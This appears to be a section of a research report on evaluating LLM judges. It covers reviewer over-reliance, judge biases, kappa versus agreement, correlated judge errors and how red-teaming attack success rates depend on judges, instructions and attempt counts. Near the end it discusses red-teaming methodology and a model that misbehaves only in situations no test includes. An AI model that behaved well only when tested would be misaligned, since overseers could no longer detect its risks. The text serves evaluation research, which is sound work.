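The rates probably do not carry over to a good judge in 2026, which may be wrong in 2% of cases, whereas the HR assistant was wrong in half. Someone who has approved 49 correct verdicts in a row has had little practice at finding errors and little reason to expect one. Their attention would probably drop, but none of these experiments varied the error rate to find out. Mistaken corrections also matter more when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches half of the errors still introduces more than they fix if they wrongly overturn just over 1% of the correct verdicts.

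Better explanations could reduce over-reliance or increase it. A clear explanation can help a reviewer find the relevant sentence in a long document, but it can also persuade them of something false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would cancel the benefit of having a human involved. The table above suggests that a 2024 model's explanations could already have some of this effect. The risk is probably greater for criteria such as tone, because reviewers have no document to check the explanation against.

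### Designing the review

One precaution is to record the reviewer's verdict before showing them the judge's. A similar step in writing tasks, the Formulate condition, had no significant benefit, but Buçinca and colleagues found that this kind of step reduced over-reliance in decisions. Extending it to judges is an inference, but the case for it holds even if the judge later sways the reviewer, because the first verdict stays on file. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which calls uncritical approval the "rubber-stamp effect", recommends comparing fully manual labels with labels that people produced by checking a model's. The difference between them measures the judge's influence.

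To give an independent verdict, the reviewer has to grade each output from scratch, which gives up most of the time a judge was supposed to save. A team can limit this loss by collecting independent verdicts for only a random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides formulas for the size of that sample. It treats the human ratings as the main measurement and the judge's as cheap additional data, so the better the judge's ratings predict the human ones, the fewer human ratings a study needs.

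For the remaining cases, a tool could show the passages relevant to a verdict and hide the verdict and its explanation until the reviewer has decided. Jain and colleagues tested this directly for factual accuracy. When the AI is right, hiding its verdict and explanation makes reviewers less accurate (79.3% against 86%), and the later round suggests that experienced reviewers may gain nothing from this approach. For criteria such as tone, the output itself may be the only evidence to show.

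A team also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch, and ordinary review cannot reveal this because nobody knows which approved verdicts were wrong. The team could find out by seeding, which means taking outputs whose correct verdict is not in doubt, attaching a wrong verdict with a convincing explanation, and mixing them in with the real cases. Companies that hire people to label rare events such as fraud or safety incidents often build quality checks into the work, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026). None of the experiments above tested whether seeding makes reviewers of judges more careful, so the argument for it is an inference. But the HR study used the same method to measure over-reliance. Its researchers chose the wrong suggestions in advance and counted how many were accepted.

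Seeding needs more cases than a team might expect. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 49% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. Someone has to write those hundred cases, reviewers have to spend time on them, and the team has to remove them before using the results. The seeds should resemble mistakes the judge has made, because obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are.

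The team should also count how often reviewers wrongly overturn verdicts, using seeded cases where the judge is clearly right. Reviewers who know that some verdicts are planted may become suspicious of all of them, which would look like an improvement if the team measured only the catch rate.

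## Tests of automated judges and of red-teaming results

A team that cannot rely on reviewers to catch a judge's errors can also test the judge directly. Ashktorab's group built two automatic checks that need no human labels. EvalAssist repeats each judgment with the order reversed, and a separate method estimates how uncertain the judge is about a rating. Both checks detect only unstable verdicts, so they miss errors that the judge makes consistently and confidently.

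### Reversing the order

If a judge picks a different winner when two outputs swap places, it may favour a position, or it may be inconsistent and would have changed its verdict anyway. Repeating the judgment in the original order can separate these explanations. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges and measured how often each judge repeated its own verdict. They concluded that positional bias is not random noise and found that it depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two outputs. This supports the EvalAssist team's view that a changed verdict is a sign of uncertainty.

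A judge can also be very consistent and very biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (reliability of 0.992 out of 1). Yet it chose the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. A developer who checked only consistency would have rated it among the best. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position.

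A judge with a small average preference for one position can still change many verdicts when the answers are reordered, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. GPT-4o-mini favoured one position by less than five percentage points on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but 12.7% of its verdicts changed with the order. On JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers, 38% changed. EvalAssist's flag on each pair is therefore more useful here than an average.

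Making a judge more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-4's prompt in 2023, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped rose from 65% to 77.5%, but GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same.

### Estimating uncertainty

In the group's other check, *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), including Ashktorab, tested how much a judge's rating depends on the assessment it writes beforehand, since that assessment may push it towards a particular rating.

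The judge first writes a separate assessment in favour of each possible rating. For a yes-or-no criterion, it makes a case for "yes" and a case for "no". The software then puts each assessment into a prompt and reads off the probability of every rating. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

| Assessment in the prompt | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for "yes" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
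| Argues for "no" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.175 |

The software averages each column and compares the averages with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the average for "yes" exceeds it and the verdict gets a "low uncertainty" label. The judge gave "yes" the higher probability even after its prompt included a case for "no". If that case had raised the probability of "no" to 0.90, the averages would have been 0.525 and 0.475, and the label would have been "high uncertainty".

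For each output, the method needs *n* assessments and *n*² probabilities, where *n* is the number of possible ratings. That is four probabilities for a yes-or-no criterion and 25 for a five-point scale, or 25,000 for a thousand outputs rated on that scale. Although the paper's title calls the method "black-box", it needs access to the model's probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' 2026 study do not offer.

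Wagner and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks with three models, all now old, and reported a strong correlation between low uncertainty and accuracy. One exception was news summaries, where the ratings Llama-3-70B gave with low uncertainty matched the human ratings only 26% of the time. A team that sent only the uncertain ratings to a person would have missed most of the disagreements in this group.

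This failure makes sense because the method measures how hard it is to argue a judge out of its rating, and a judge with the wrong standard may be very hard to move. The later *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a range of scores and sets its width by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses cases with known answers. This brings human ratings back into the estimate, so the range can widen when the judge and people disagree. The range becomes less reliable the more new cases differ from those with known answers.

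### Changes that should not affect a verdict

Irrelevant features other than position can also sway a judge. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, list 12 biases and test for them with a framework called CALM. Werner Geyer, who often writes with Ashktorab, is a co-author, so the work is not fully independent of her group.

For most of the biases, CALM makes a change that should not matter and records how often the verdict stays the same. The change might be a fake citation in one answer, or a note telling the judge that 90% of people prefer that answer. CALM also repeats the judgment with nothing changed, which gives a baseline. These are some of the results, as the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same:

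| Judge | Factual questions: nothing changed | Factual questions: emotional tone added | Preference data: nothing changed | Preference data: order swapped | Preference data: fake citation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0 | 65.3 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.9 | 66.0 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 86.5 |

Claude-3.5 almost never changed its verdict on a factual question when asked twice, but a change of tone altered a third of its verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict 85.6% of the time when asked again with no swap and 81.8% of the time when the order was swapped, so the second figure alone would overstate its positional bias.

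Whether tone is irrelevant depends on the criterion. Tone should affect the grade of a reply to a hospital patient but not that of a maths answer. The percentages in the table measure only stability, so a judge that always picked the worse answer would score 100%.

The judges in that table date from 2024, and at least one bias seems to have weakened since. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.01 at most) between an answer's extra length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one prompt template and turned off the models' built-in reasoning. Tests that change one feature at a time can only find biases that someone thought to look for, so others may still be undocumented. Partly for that reason, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a way to correct several biases at once.

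### How agreement hides missed errors

Checking whether a judge is right requires correct answers to compare its judgments with. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), of the National University of Singapore and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, made this comparison in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and then had the same models judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

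Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The Singapore team's summary, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, attributes these rates to all 14 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

Suppose a judge passes 96% of correct outputs and rejects 25% of wrong ones. If it grades 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct, it passes 768 of the correct outputs and rejects 50 of the 200 wrong ones. It therefore agrees with a perfect human grader on 818 outputs, or 81.8%. A judge that passed everything would agree on 80%.

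Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, separates these judges much better. The formula is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if the judge gave the same number of passes at random. Here, *e* is about 0.751, which gives a kappa of 0.27.

| Judge | Correct outputs passed (of 800) | Wrong outputs caught (of 200) | Agreement | Kappa |
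|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 800 | 0 | 80.0% | 0 |
| Rates of 96% and 25% | 768 | 50 | 81.8% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates | 670 | 107 | 77.7% | 0.35 |

Ranking the judges by agreement would put Gemini 2.5 Pro last, below a judge that reads nothing, although it catches more than twice as many wrong outputs as the judge with the highest agreement. It also rejects 130 correct outputs, which may be too many if a person has to recheck each one. Whether it is the better choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Reporting both error rates shows this trade-off, which a single score of either kind would hide.

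Norman and colleagues also recommend kappa, but one of their arguments for it overstates the effect of chance. On MT-Bench, they found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. But if chance agreement is one in three, as they assume, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arose because they included pairs that people had called ties in the kappa calculation but left them out of the agreement calculation.

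A team that knows a judge's error rates can correct the judge's overall result. The judge in the example passes 918 of the 1,000 outputs, which suggests that 91.8% are correct. The true share is (*p* − (1 − *w*))/(*a* + *w* − 1), where *p* is the pass rate, *a* is the share of correct outputs the judge accepts and *w* is the share of wrong outputs it catches. That gives (0.918 − 0.75)/0.21, or 80%.

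Jain, Ahmed and colleagues built a more complex version that estimates the rates of all 14 judges together. With human labels for five models' feedback, its largest error was 1.2 percentage points. The simple formula is sensitive to errors in *w* when a judge catches few errors. If *w* was really 25% but the team thought it was 20%, the estimate would be 74%, and if they thought it was 30%, the estimate would be 84%. The correction also applies only to the total, so the team still would not know which 150 of the 918 passed outputs are wrong.

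### Current judges and panels of judges

Newer models are more accurate on many tests, but no single score holds across tasks. In Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.88 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, and 0.61 on JudgeBench.

Some judges in late 2026 still missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. *UDHRBench*, the human rights benchmark, found this pattern in Grok, Gemini and an Arabic-focused model called Fanar, and the opposite in ChatGPT. These comparisons use counts, which depend on how many violations the dataset contains, rather than error rates like those the Singapore team measured. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the violations. A team that drops blocked cases from its results loses some of the cases it most needs to see.

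A panel of several judges can still miss most errors. In the Singapore study, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges tended to miss the same cases. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised that to 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The team needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

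Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, looked for the same problem in GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, each model was 91–93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. By the researchers' formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation, three such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

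On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was 68% accurate. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since three strong models are sometimes right when they all reject a human label. The researchers found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten smaller models. This finding is less reassuring for judges with 92% accuracy, because a few bad labels would make up a large share of their apparent errors.

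### What red-teamers decide to count

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or produce harmful output. dblp's bibliography of Ashktorab's work, updated in November 2025, lists no red-teaming study. The closest entries are two papers. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which has 23 authors, describes an IBM model that detects risky content. A 2021 paper describes a game for studying data poisoning, which is when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

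Red-teaming still depends on judges, because a person or a program has to decide which attempts succeeded. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts or goals judged to have produced the unwanted output. Suppose 2% of attempts really succeed, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies. The reported rate will be 6.9%, and most of the reported successes will be false alarms.

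In red-teaming, people also choose what counts as harmful. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Adriana Alvarado Garcia works at IBM Research, but Ashktorab was not involved. The interviewees' backgrounds affected whether they saw the work as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Some wrote datasets from scratch, while others adapted existing ones or drew on people's conversations with models.

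Datasets also define harm differently. As Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe them, HH-RLHF relies on people's preferences between outputs, AdvBench on whether a model breaks its safety constraints, and HarmBench on a fixed list of harms. A reply that subtly demeans speakers of a dialect might count as harmful only under the first definition, so a model that gives such replies could look unsafe on HH-RLHF and safe on the other two.

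The researchers also found that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. A dataset of single English prompts cannot reveal a harm that builds up over a long conversation or appears only in another language. Interviews are good evidence that practitioners make these choices, but they cannot show how much each choice changes a success rate.

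### How instructions change the result

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues measured the effect of how red-teaming instructions are worded. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name different harms, more or less precisely, which gave 45 versions. One model used every version to attack five target models, including a copy of itself, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the 20,812 usable replies.

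| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The results for the harm and for how precisely the instructions named it are the strongest, because the researchers deliberately varied only those two things. A typical change in the category of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because they depend on comparing which of the five original texts had them and which did not, and any other difference between the texts could explain the gap. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a frontier model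 as the attacker and as the target.

Two companies could therefore report different success rates for the same model just because they gave their testers different instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them when the full text could help an attacker. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a low rate reflects a robust model or narrow instructions. Feffer and Sinha (2024) had warned in an earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

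### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For a chance of 1% per attempt:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

Two teams could correctly report success rates of 1% and 98% for the same model if the first counted successful attempts and the second counted goals that its testers reached at least once in 392 tries. Feffer and colleagues found red-teaming exercises that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, some with a fixed number of queries and others that continued until the results settled. They cite a 2025 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, on the general problem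 of comparing success rates.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. An average of 1% could mean that attempts at one goal in a hundred always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do. In that case, 392 attempts at each goal would still achieve only 1% of the goals. To distinguish these cases, a report needs to give the number of attempts per goal, the results for each goal, and the rule for counting a success.

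### Behaviour that the tests do not bring out

More attempts and better judges help only if the tests bring out the behaviour in question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised this limit in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess matched Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but it was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

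Grading visible outputs more accurately does not remove that limit. Suppose a model behaves badly only in a situation that no test includes. Every test output would deserve to pass, so a perfect judge would pass them all and agree with human graders 100% of the time. To find the problem, testers would have to create that situation or examine something other than the outputs.
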